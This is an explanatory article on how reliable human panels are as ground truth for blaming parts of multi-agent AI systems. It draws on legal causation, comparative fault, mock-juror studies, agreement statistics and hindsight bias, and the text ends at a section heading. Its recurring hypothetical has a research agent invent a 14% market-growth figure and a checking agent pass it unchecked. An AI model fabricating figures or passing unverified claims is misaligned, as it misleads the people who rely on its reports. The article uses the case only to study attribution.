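# How reliable are human panels as ground truth for blaming parts of an AI system?

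## What a panel would have to get right to serve as ground truth

Failure attribution means finding out which part of a system was responsible for a failure. It has become a research topic in AI because many AI products now consist of several agents, which are programs that are built on language models, take actions and pass their results to one another. A person or another language model can read the record of a failed run and identify the part responsible. Anyone who wants to use a model for this has to check its answers against something, often the judgment of a human panel, meaning two or more people who judge the same failure. Researchers use the term *ground truth* for the answers they treat as correct when they score a method, but those answers can be wrong.

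In a hypothetical case, a consulting firm uses two AI agents to prepare a market study. The research agent looks for the market's yearly growth, finds no figure and makes up 14%. The checking agent, whose only job is to compare every number in the draft with its source, passes the draft. A human analyst reads the study, signs it and sends it to the client. The client builds a warehouse because of the 14% figure, but true growth is 3%, and the client loses a lot of money. A panel would have to decide who is to blame.

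### Cause, fault and repair

That question contains at least three, and they have different answers.

The causal question is how far each party's conduct made the harm happen, whether or not the conduct was wrong. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the test as a simple and often reliable way of ruling causes out. In this case, the client would have kept its money if the research agent had left the gap open, the checking agent had flagged the number, or the analyst had refused to sign. All three therefore count as causes, and the test does not rank them. The test also fails when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot counts as a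 cause of his death.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a graded measure that handles such cases. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's conduct. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has a degree of 1, because switching that one vote changes the result. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If two research agents had independently made up the same 14%, each would get 1/2. In the case as it stands, each of the three parties gets 1. These degrees do not sum to 100%, and the measure does not require them to. A panel that divides 100 points among the three must be weighing something besides causation.

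A panel assigning blame is usually weighing fault, meaning how far a party's conduct fell below what its role required. Fault can differ from causal contribution, as an English case of 1949 shows. A man riding on the outside steps of a dustcart died when a bus hit it. Lord Justice Denning remarked that standing there is an equally potent cause of the damage whether the person is a careless employee or a boy at play, but their blameworthiness may be very different. Goudkamp and Klar, in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence*, trace the idea of "causal potency" in British law to that remark.

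Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, model how people get from a bad event to a judgment of fault. People notice that something has gone wrong, look for an agent who caused it and decide whether the agent did it on purpose. If so, they consider its reasons. If not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. Those last two questions matter most in the market study. The checking agent had an explicit duty to catch exactly this error. The analyst had a duty too, but how serious the lapse was depends on facts that a panel may not have: whether the source list came with the draft, how many hours the firm allowed for reading it, and whether anyone had told the analyst that the numbers were already checked.

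A panel would also have to consider what each party could have known. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame here means the responsibility a party should expect to bear, given what it knows.

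The remaining question is which agent's repair would help most in future. Having the checking agent reject any number without a link to its source would stop this failure and many others like it, with little effort. Training the research agent never to invent figures would be harder, and having the analyst recheck every number would undo most of the saving from using agents. Legal theory has a version of this approach. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar, proposed placing responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost.

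Work on AI failures tends to treat the cause of a failure and the place to repair it as the same thing. *DCFA* (2026) presents a method for attributing failures among agents by finding the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. It calls this error the "most actionable point for repairing task failure". In the market study, the earliest such mistake is the made-up figure, but the easiest repair is at the next step.

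People do not separate cause from fault on their own. In three experiments, *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that participants rated actors who had relevant knowledge as more causal of an outcome than ignorant actors who had done the same thing. Participants thought of more ways the knowledgeable actors could have changed the outcome. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) goes further and argues that people form a hypothesis about blame early, then adjust their standards of evidence to support it. If this is right, a panel's causal ratings partly reflect its view of fault.

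The usual wording, which asks about "responsibility", makes matters worse because the word is ambiguous. Malle and his co-authors leave it out of their model as "hopelessly equivocal", citing a study in which it covered causality, foreknowledge, intentionality and wrongfulness. Two reviewers who divide "responsibility" differently in the market study may agree on every fact and every duty but have understood the question differently.

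### How courts divide fault

Courts have asked panels for percentages for decades under comparative fault rules. The jury, or a judge sitting alone, gives each party a share of the responsibility, the shares sum to 100%, and the court cuts the claimant's damages by the claimant's own share. Suppose the client lost $1 million and a jury puts 30% on the client for ignoring a warning that the figures were provisional. The client recovers $700,000. Under the "pure" form of the rule, the same arithmetic applies however large the claimant's share, so a claimant who bears 63% still recovers 37% (Votruba 2020, *Dividing Responsibility*). Most American states add a threshold. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, claimants recover nothing if they are 50% or more at fault in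 ten states, and 51% or more in 25. Ten states generally keep the pure form, though one of them, New York, now bars claimants who are mostly at fault in certain motor-accident suits. Four states and the District of Columbia keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing. South Dakota compares fault only where the claimant's was slight.

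Under the threshold rules, small differences of opinion about fault can make large differences in payment. At 49% fault, the client would collect $510,000 in any of the 45 states with a pure or a threshold rule. At 50% it would collect $500,000 or nothing, depending on the state, and at 51% it would collect nothing in all 35 threshold states. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Louisiana joined the threshold states for accidents from January 1, 2026, under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025). A threshold rule needs a panel that can distinguish 49% fault from 51%.

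The law gives panels little help, and much of its guidance mixes cause with fault. The American Law Institute's Restatement of the law on apportionment lists two factors, the nature of each person's risky conduct, including their awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. The Washington State Legislature's *"Fault" defined* (1981) also requires a comparison of fault to consider both. Canadian courts compare only blameworthiness, and Goudkamp and Klar think they are right. They argue that judges elsewhere have never explained what it means for one cause to be stronger than another, and mostly mention the criterion and then ignore it. This is a serious objection to treating a verdict as a measurement of causation. Appeals don't provide a check on accuracy either, because higher courts seldom change a division of fault.

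A court would also consider different parties. Modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies responsible, so it would exclude the research agent and the checking agent. The jury would divide fault among the client, the analyst, the consulting firm and perhaps the agents' developers. A party can even be liable for harm it didn't cause, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence because it bears that risk. A verdict in the market study could therefore be sound without showing which agent to repair.

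### What an automated attributor does

An automated attributor is a program, usually a language model, that reads the trace of a failed run (the recorded sequence of messages, actions and tool results) and names the responsible agent, the responsible step or both. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task and tested three methods. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once. In the second, it goes through the trace step by step and stops at the first mistake it sees. In the third, it picks the half of the trace that contains the mistake and keeps halving until one step remains. They wanted to reduce the labor of attribution, because annotating 184 failures by hand took their three experts between 23 and 31 hours each.

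Scoring is simple once a label exists. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the attributor names the labeled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the agent acting at the named step is the labeled agent. Suppose the research agent acts at steps 2 and 4 of the market study and invents the 14% at step 4, the checking agent passes the draft at step 9, and the label is step 4. An attributor that names step 2 gets the agent right but the step wrong. One that names step 9 gets both wrong, even if the developer would have learned more from that answer.

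*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a final pass or fail does not identify the faulty step, so the label has to come from elsewhere. Some benchmark builders plant an error at a step they choose. For failures that arise on their own, benchmark builders have mostly relied on people, and any mistake in those people's labels carries into every score. There may also be no single right label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a failure in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts an attempt to write code first, so the two reasonably mark different steps as the failure.

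### Agreement without correctness

A panel's judgments should be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree, and validity is how well a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. A panel can be reliable without being valid. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity rather than careless work. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where raters can agree closely about which pupils are engaged but still produce labels that train an AI system to overlook quiet pupils.

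It would be easy to do the same with the market study. If the reviewers were told to name whichever agent first wrote the wrong number, nearly all of them would name the research agent. Their answer would be valid for where the error entered, but it would be no evidence of which agent fell furthest below the required standard.

Other threats to validity come from what the reviewers know. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, so a 14% growth rate looks more suspicious to a panel that has heard about the empty warehouse than it did to the analyst. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when its result is worse, as when a panel blames the analyst more for the same signature if the loss was $10 million rather than $10,000. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen beforehand, such as an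 internal memo's figure of 70% for the analyst's share of the blame. Panel members usually read the same file, so these biases tend to push their judgments in the same direction.

A bigger panel does not remove biases that all reviewers share. Each reviewer's answer can be treated as the right answer, plus the shared bias, plus a personal deviation that is as likely to be high as low. Averaging makes the personal deviations cancel but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Suppose that the analyst's correct share of fault is 20%, that knowing about the loss adds 15 points to every reviewer's figure, and that individual answers scatter around the result with a standard deviation of 24 points. A single reviewer's typical error is then about 28 points, the square root of 15² + 24². With sixteen independent reviewers, the scatter of the average falls to 24/√16, or 6 points, and the typical error falls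 to about 16. With 576 reviewers, the scatter is only 1 point, but the average is still near 35%, about 15 points too high.

In practice, reviewers may only partly share their biases. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) as the number of independent members equivalent to a panel of k whose biases correlate at ρ. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would, so the panel stays almost as biased as one member, even though its random noise falls to 0.29 of one member's.

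The best measurements of this effect come from panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51, so even their unanimous vote amounted to fewer than four independent opinions. These figures do not carry over to human panels, whose members may share more or fewer errors than language models do. But unanimity is weak evidence until one knows how the members formed their opinions. Discussion weakens it further, because people who talk until they agree have in effect given one answer.

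### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters who have few labels to choose from, or who use one label most of the time, since they will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each name one culprit in 100 failures like the market study. Reviewer A picks the research agent 60 times, the checking agent 20 times and the human signer 20 times, while reviewer B's counts are 50, 30 and 20. If they chose independently at those rates, they would match on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40% of cases. They actually match on 70%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5, which means the reviewers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports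 the common convention that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. These cut-offs do not follow from the formula. Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two raters.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer dominates. If both reviewers named the research agent every time, expected agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero, so kappa would be undefined rather than perfect, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes. Kappa can also mislead in less extreme cases. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa on that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846. A set of failures in which the first agent is nearly always at fault would be prone to the same problem, so a report of agreement on it should give raw agreement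 alongside kappa.

Basic kappa treats every mismatch as total disagreement, which works when reviewers name a part but not when they give percentages. Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst choose how to measure the distance between two answers, and it works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For shares of fault, analysts usually use the squared difference, so two reviewers who put the signer's share at 60% and 65% add 25 to the disagreement, while two who put it at 60% and 10% add 2,500.

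The intraclass correlation looks at percentages from another side. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases and not from the raters. Imagine a collection of failures in which the signer's deserved share varies from case to case with a variance of 200, while raters looking at the same case vary around it with a variance of 300. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is 200/(200 + 300) = 0.4, which is poor. Averaging six raters divides the 300 by six, and the correlation becomes 200/(200 + 50) = 0.8. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and n the number of raters whose answers one averages:

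reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and n = 6, the formula gives 2.4/3, again 0.8. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade, below the level that Krippendorff regards as reliable, and a reliability of 0.802 for the panel's mean grade, about what the formula gives for three raters. The reliability of blame judgments therefore depends on whether they come from a single reviewer or the average of several, and a study has to state which.

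None of these statistics can distinguish a real difference between cases from an error that all the raters share. Suppose the six raters in the earlier example all have outcome bias, so they add points to the signer's share when the client's loss was large and subtract points when it was small. If the bias is unrelated to the deserved shares and adds 100 to the variance between cases, the panel becomes less accurate, but the single-rater correlation rises from 0.4 to 300/600, or 0.5, and the six-rater reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.86.

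## Mock-juror experiments on dividing fault

In a mock-juror experiment, researchers give many people the same invented case and ask each for a verdict. Since everyone gets the same facts, differences between the verdicts must come from the people. A real case normally gets only one jury, so nobody learns what another jury would have decided.

### One accident, many divisions

Votruba recruited 210 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. They read five sentences about an accident. Early in the morning, a driver named Rick is speeding on a wet, foggy and almost empty road. He hits a city bus that has run out of gas and sticks out slightly into the road, even though its driver tried to pull over.

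The participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five factors. Rick's driving stands for the defendant's conduct and the position of the bus for the claimant's. The other three were the road and weather, luck, and anything else. Only afterwards did the participants read a definition of negligence and say whether Rick had been negligent. Of the 200 who answered, 35 said no, and Votruba left them out of the analysis. The remaining 165 divided responsibility like this:

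| Factor | Average share | Standard deviation | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick's driving | 63.3% | 26.7 points | 100% |
| Position of the bus | 17.0% | 16.8 points | 80% |
| Road and weather | 14.9% | 14.5 points | 70% |
| Luck | 2.6% | 6.2 points | 40% |
| Other | 1.5% | 5.6 points | 40% |

Participants assigned Rick between 0% and 100% of the responsibility, so at least one person called him negligent but gave his driving none of it. About 58% gave him more than half, 16% exactly half and 26% less than half.

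A standard deviation of 27 points is very large on this scale, as numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 would have one of about 29. Three-quarters of the participants gave Rick at least half, so they clearly weren't guessing, but their individual figures varied almost as much as random guesses would. If twelve such people answered independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and two panels of twelve would typically differ by about 11. Reducing that standard deviation to one point would take about 700 people.

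Most participants also answered in round numbers. Of the 165, 130 gave Rick a multiple of ten, 29 gave another multiple of five, and six gave some other number. People who think in tens don't make the fine distinctions around 50% that threshold rules depend on. Votruba cites a legal treatise in which lawyers report that jurors like to split fault evenly. An even split leaves the claimant with nothing in the states that bar recovery at 50%.

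Votruba expected the fault assigned to Rick to vary partly because of attributional tendencies, or how much people explain behavior by character or by circumstances. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "How people behave is mostly determined by their personality". Those who favored character explanations assigned Rick more fault, and those who favored circumstances assigned him less. Together the two tendencies explained 6% of the variation.

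The ambiguous word "responsible" in the question may explain some of the other 94%. The person who gave the road and weather 70% was almost certainly not dividing fault, because fog can cause a crash but can't fall below a standard of care. The wording of legal instructions may affect answers in the same way. Leach, Leach and colleagues (2025) call for more experiments on this wording in *Does the Way We Communicate the Ordinary Care Standard to Jurors*.

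Participants did not always set payments that matched the percentages of responsibility they had assigned. Votruba told them that the damage came to $100,000 and that a defendant pays only for his own portion, then asked what Rick should pay. A consistent person would charge him $1,000 for each percentage point. The average payment, $65,513, was close to the amount implied by the average share, because individual inconsistencies mostly cancelled out. But each extra percentage point added only $643 on average, and the shares explained just 29% of the variation in payments.

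### Counting fault twice

Under comparative fault, the jury is supposed to state the claimant's full loss, because the court later reduces the award by the claimant's share of the fault. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors lowered the figure themselves for a partly negligent claimant, against their instructions. The finding comes from two experiments by Zickafoose and Bornstein (1999) that varied how negligent the patient had been in a medical malpractice case. Awards were lower for the negligent patient in both experiments, and college students answered much like people called for jury duty. When jurors set four kinds of damages separately, only the damages for bodily harm fell.

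The effect is called double discounting. If a claimant loses $100,000 and is 30% at fault, a jury that discounts for the full 30% awards $70,000. The court then takes off another 30%, so the claimant receives $49,000 and bears 51% of the loss. If the claimant's share of fault is f, a full double discount lets the claimant recover (1 − f)² of the loss, so a claimant who is 10% at fault bears 19% of the loss and one who is 50% at fault bears 75%.

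The jurors' view of fault therefore affected more than the percentage on the verdict form. Similarly, a panel asked to rate both how serious an AI failure was and how much of it one agent caused could let that agent's lapse affect both ratings. Multiplying the two ratings would then count the lapse twice.

Greene describes other ways that mock jurors mix questions the law keeps separate. They have used the defendant's bad conduct, which should affect only liability, to set compensation. They have also held claimants accountable for legally blameless actions.

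### Corporations and deep pockets

Court records show larger awards against corporations than against individuals in similar cases. Critics of American juries often say that juries make rich defendants pay because they can afford it, but corporations differ from individuals in more than money. In *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, MacCoun (1996) used two experiments to separate the effect of wealth from that of corporate identity.

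In one experiment, MacCoun had 256 members of the jury pool in Ventura County, California, each judge six injury cases. In one case, a customer slips on spilled yogurt in a snack shop. Depending on the version, the shop belonged to a man who ran it alone, a man who owned a profitable chain of five, or a corporation that owned the same five shops. MacCoun combined each verdict with the juror's confidence in it to make a 14-point scale, on which 14 meant complete confidence that the defendant was liable. The corporation averaged 9.6, the wealthy man 9.0 and the poor man 8.9, so corporate identity made a small difference and wealth made no detectable difference. Making the evidence of fault clear instead of ambiguous had a much larger effect, raising the average from 7.0 to 11.3.

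The jurors also rated how likely it was that the defendant had caused the injury. They gave the corporation 3.30 out of 5 and the wealthy man 3.04, although the events were the same and the defendant's identity should not have affected this rating. A different standard for corporations might have been defensible in judging conduct, but the ratings of carelessness, recklessness, intent and foreseeability did not differ significantly between the two defendants.

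In the other experiment, 209 people judged the case of a worker who fell ill after landscaping a property. Whether the defendant was a corporation or a wealthy man had no significant effect on liability this time, but jurors saw the corporation as relatively more to blame. When the land was for the defendant's own use, the average award was $142,052 against the corporation and $85,000 against the wealthy man, counting verdicts of no liability as zero. When the land was for business, the two defendants fared about the same.

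One weakness is that jurors thought the corporation was richer than the wealthy man, even though MacCoun had assigned both the same assets. Adjusting for perceived wealth removed the overall effect on liability in the snack-shop experiment. MacCoun replies that jurors saw a wealth gap about three times as large between the poor man and the wealthy man, yet treated those two alike. That is a good reason to doubt that perceived wealth caused the difference in liability.

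It is harder to say whether the difference is a bias. Tort law adjusts its standard of reasonable care for some traits of the actor, such as blindness, and jurors may expect more of a reasonable corporation than of a reasonable person. In the market study, a panel might blame a consulting firm more than a freelance analyst for signing the same draft. Without a settled standard for each, nobody could show that the panel was wrong.

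### What jurors bring with them

*Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages* (Diamond, Saks and Landsman, 1998) reports a much more realistic experiment. For $100 each, 1,042 adults from Cook County, Illinois, spent a day as jurors and watched a two-and-a-half-hour trial played by actors. A plasterer was suing the maker of a fireproofing material that he blamed for his lung disease, and the company blamed his smoking. The jurors decided liability and damages but did not divide fault in percentages, so the study is better evidence of why jurors disagree than of how much they would disagree about fault shares.

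The researchers deliberately made liability ambiguous, and 51% of the jurors sided with Boyd. Some jurors saw a weak version of his case, in which the material was at 10% of his building sites and he smoked two packs a day even after he fell ill. Others saw a stronger version, in which the material was at 30% of the sites and he smoked four or five cigarettes a day and quit at the first sign of trouble. The company was liable according to 46% of jurors who saw the weak version and 57% of those who saw the stronger one.

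Information about the jurors helped only a little more in predicting verdicts. Ten background characteristics, including age, income and education, explained about 5% of the variation in verdicts, and nine attitudes explained about 12%. A single question, whether people who win lawsuits generally get too much or too little, explained 7%, more than all the background characteristics together. Using the version of the trial and everything measured about the juror, the researchers could predict 67% of verdicts, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They could predict the size of awards even less well. The only consistent predictor of award size was how much money the juror had thought various injuries were worth before the trial.

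Diamond and colleagues suggest that the unexplained variation in awards comes either from traits they didn't measure or from randomness in the judgments. If the cause is randomness, asking one panelist several times could partly replace asking several people, but if it is stable traits, only asking different people will help. Having the same jurors judge the same case again some months later would help tell the two apart.

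They propose going back from six jurors to the traditional twelve, which reduces the influence of any one unusual juror, and giving jurors better reference points. After the researchers cut back the most extreme figures, the standard deviation of awards was 75% of the mean for lost earnings and medical costs, and 154% for pain and suffering. Jurors had heard expert figures for the earnings and costs but had almost no guidance on pain and suffering. An earlier experiment by Saks and others had found that showing mock jurors the range of awards in comparable cases could substantially reduce the variation.

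Someone has to choose the comparable cases, though. For a broken right arm, the comparison could include everyone with that injury, only people over 65, or only right-handed people. If past juries set the wrong amounts, new jurors who see those amounts will agree more closely on wrong answers.

### Agreement on order, disagreement on amounts

Jurors may agree about how bad something was and still disagree about what number to put on it. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein tested this in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998) with punitive damages, the extra money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment. The study, which Exxon paid for, drew its 899 participants from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and used ten short stories in which a customer sues a company over an injury.

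People largely agreed on how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severely it should be punished, but their dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, a less technical account of the same study, report that the agreement held across sex, race, income, age and education, and that people agreed more on how the cases ranked than on the exact ratings. They limit the finding to product liability and leave open whether it would hold for other kinds of cases, such as sexual harassment.

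Their explanation is that a dollar scale has no upper end and jurors have no shared sense of how many dollars match a given level of outrage. Suppose one juror awards $100,000 in a mild case and $1 million in a bad one, while another awards $10 million and $100 million. Both think the bad case deserves ten times the punishment, but the second juror's awards are a hundred times larger. A rating scale with fixed ends prevents most of this difference.

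Fault percentages must fall between 0% and 100%. For Rick's share, the standard deviation was 42% of the mean, much lower than for either kind of award in Boyd's case, but the percentages were still almost as scattered as random numbers within that range. Participants agreed more on the order of fault. At least 74% put Rick first or tied for first, since anyone who gave him at least half the fault must have done so. This suggests that a panel can identify the main culprit more reliably than the culprit's share.

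The comparison with punitive damages is limited because those participants rated whole cases, while a panel dividing fault has to compare several parties within one case. Sunstein and his co-authors also found that people who see a case by itself tend to rate it near the middle of a fixed scale, which makes it harder to tell cases apart. A panel that reviews failures one at a time may therefore tend to divide fault evenly. Showing reviewers several failures together could reduce this tendency.

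### Does deliberation help?

Comparing juries that hear the same case is a better test of deliberation than looking for agreement within one jury, which has to return a single verdict. The test is whether the juries' verdicts differ less than their members' views did at the start.

Diamond and colleagues could check this because they put 720 of their jurors into 120 juries of six. They compared 24 juries that awarded damages with 97 of the people on them who had favored Boyd before discussion. Deliberation nearly eliminated extreme figures. For earnings and medical costs, the standard deviation fell from 271% of the mean among individuals to 78% among juries, but most of that drop came from a few individuals with extreme figures. With those figures reduced, it fell only from 84% to 78%, and for pain and suffering it fell from 179% to 147%.

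Simple averaging should have reduced the spread more than discussion did. Each jury had about four of these jurors, and averaging four independent figures halves the standard deviation, which would have brought the two numbers down to about 42% and 90%. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that discussion pooled the jurors' views efficiently. Discussion also raised the awards, with the mean for pain and suffering rising from about $292,000 to $486,000.

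Deliberation did better in an antitrust experiment by Diamond and Casper, which the same article describes. With 411 jurors on 70 juries, the standard deviation fell from 82% of the mean to 45%. Averaging six independent figures would have reduced it to about 34%, so deliberation achieved most of the reduction that averaging would have. Diamond and colleagues think jurors may pool their estimates poorly when they have no reference points, as with pain and suffering.

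*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) found that deliberation raised punitive damage awards and made already erratic awards more erratic. The paper attributes the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie, Payne and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 people. Feigenson's review of that book, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists among the book's main findings that deliberation increased both the size and the variability of awards. The members of each jury can agree with one another while the juries' awards move further apart, if deliberation raises each jury's award by a different amount.

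None of these experiments had whole juries divide fault in percentages. The closest evidence comes from *Deliberating about Dollars*, where people also rated the severity of punishment on a fixed scale. Deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. If shares of fault behaved that way, a jury that started at 70% for Rick would finish higher, and one that started at 40% would finish lower. Six-person juries drawn at random from Votruba's participants would have starting averages centered on 63%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Roughly one in nine would therefore start below half, and deliberation might move those juries further from the rest.

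When panelists divide fault by percentage, it seems safer to collect their answers separately and average them before any discussion. Discussion may still help afterwards, since one panelist may have noticed a fact that the others missed. Experiments like Votruba's would understate this benefit, because a five-sentence story contains few facts to miss.

### From vignettes to trials

Votruba's participants didn't hear from witnesses, lawyers or other jurors. In a real trial, each side argues for its own division of fault. Those arguments could narrow the spread of jurors' answers by pointing everyone to the same facts, or widen it by giving them two opposed accounts. Researchers can't determine which from a vignette study. The participants' answers also had no real consequences, which Greene considers the main weakness of simulations. Verdicts in court records did have real consequences, but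 researchers can't establish from the records what caused a verdict.

*Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that mock trials generalize less well when they leave out cross-examination or use college students. Zickafoose and Bornstein's results are somewhat reassuring about students, at least for double discounting. MacCoun argues that mock juries are good for showing that an effect exists and for explaining it, but can't measure its size in actual trials. This limit also applies to Votruba's 27 points, which come from a single accident.

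These objections are weaker when the panel is reviewing an AI failure. Much like Votruba's participants, its reviewers often read a written record with no opposing lawyers and no chance to question anyone. The main difference is that a trace can run to many pages. A longer record may settle some doubts, but it also gives two reviewers more chances to notice different things.

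## Experiments on hindsight, outcome and anchoring

To test for a bias, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same case, except for one detail that should make no difference, such as whether people know the outcome. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, that detail caused the difference. Most of these experiments measured verdicts, ratings or sums of money, and few asked people to divide fault.

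### One flood, judged before and after

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge. Ice or loose boats could catch under the bridge in winter and dam the river. An operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge, but hiring one would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This rule comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

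Some of the students heard a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard a trial in which the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same testimony to both groups, and the judge told the trial group to use only what the city could have known beforehand. In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of the trial group found that the city should have hired one.

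The groups were small, with 25 students at the meeting and 51 at the trial. By a standard calculation, the true gap is between about 11 and 54 points, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

A gap between two groups also doesn't show which group is wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. The testimony favors the planners, though. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%. If a flood needed both high water and a blockage, its yearly chance was below 10%.

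The students also estimated the probability of a flood. Those who found against the city averaged 17.8%, close to the 15.9% of the planners who wanted an operator. Those who cleared the city averaged 6.5%, close to the 7.0% of the planners who didn't want one. So hindsight changed how many people were on each side of 10%, but hardly changed the average estimate on either side. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability to fit it. If so, asking reviewers to explain their reasoning won't necessarily expose the bias.

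### How judges handle hindsight

Judges have training and experience that students lack. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published a set of experiments on American federal magistrate judges. One, described in detail in *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007), concerned a prisoner who had sued over his medical care. The trial court had dismissed the suit and penalized him for repeating claims he knew to be hopeless, and he had appealed.

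The researchers told each of 165 judges that the appeals court had upheld the penalty, thrown it out, or ordered a milder one. They then asked which of the three results had been most likely, given the facts. Of the judges told that the court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% chose that result, compared with 27.8% and 40.4% in the other two groups. On average, 57% of judges chose the result they had been told. If knowing the result had made no difference, one in three would have done so.

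These judges were predicting a court's decision, not judging anyone's conduct. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan is closer to the question of fault. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, it found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence. But Guthrie cites a study by W. Kip Viscusi that found little hindsight bias among judges at a conference on law and economics.

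The clearest exception concerns probable cause, the legal standard that American police must meet before a search. Judges may apply it before the search, when deciding whether to issue a warrant, or afterwards, when deciding whether to admit the evidence. In three experiments, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, 2011) asked 900 state and federal judges about hypothetical searches. To the researchers' surprise, the judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew the result of the search. However, knowing the result did distort their estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed.

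Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, suggest as an explanation that the judges were applying case law rather than estimating probabilities. People who have no case law to apply seem to do worse. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an earlier experiment in which students and adults called for jury duty judged a claim that the police had searched illegally. Participants sympathized more with the person suing if the search had found nothing. Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), in *Search and Reflect*, likewise found that participants were more likely to see probable cause for a car search when they knew its outcome.

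If the explanation is right, a panel reviewing an AI failure should be asked questions it can answer by applying a rule. In the market study, reviewers can use the trace to check whether the checking agent compared every number with its source. A reviewer who already knows that true growth was 3% will find it hard to judge fairly whether the analyst should have found 14% suspicious, because that is a question about probability.

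### Worse injuries, harsher ratings

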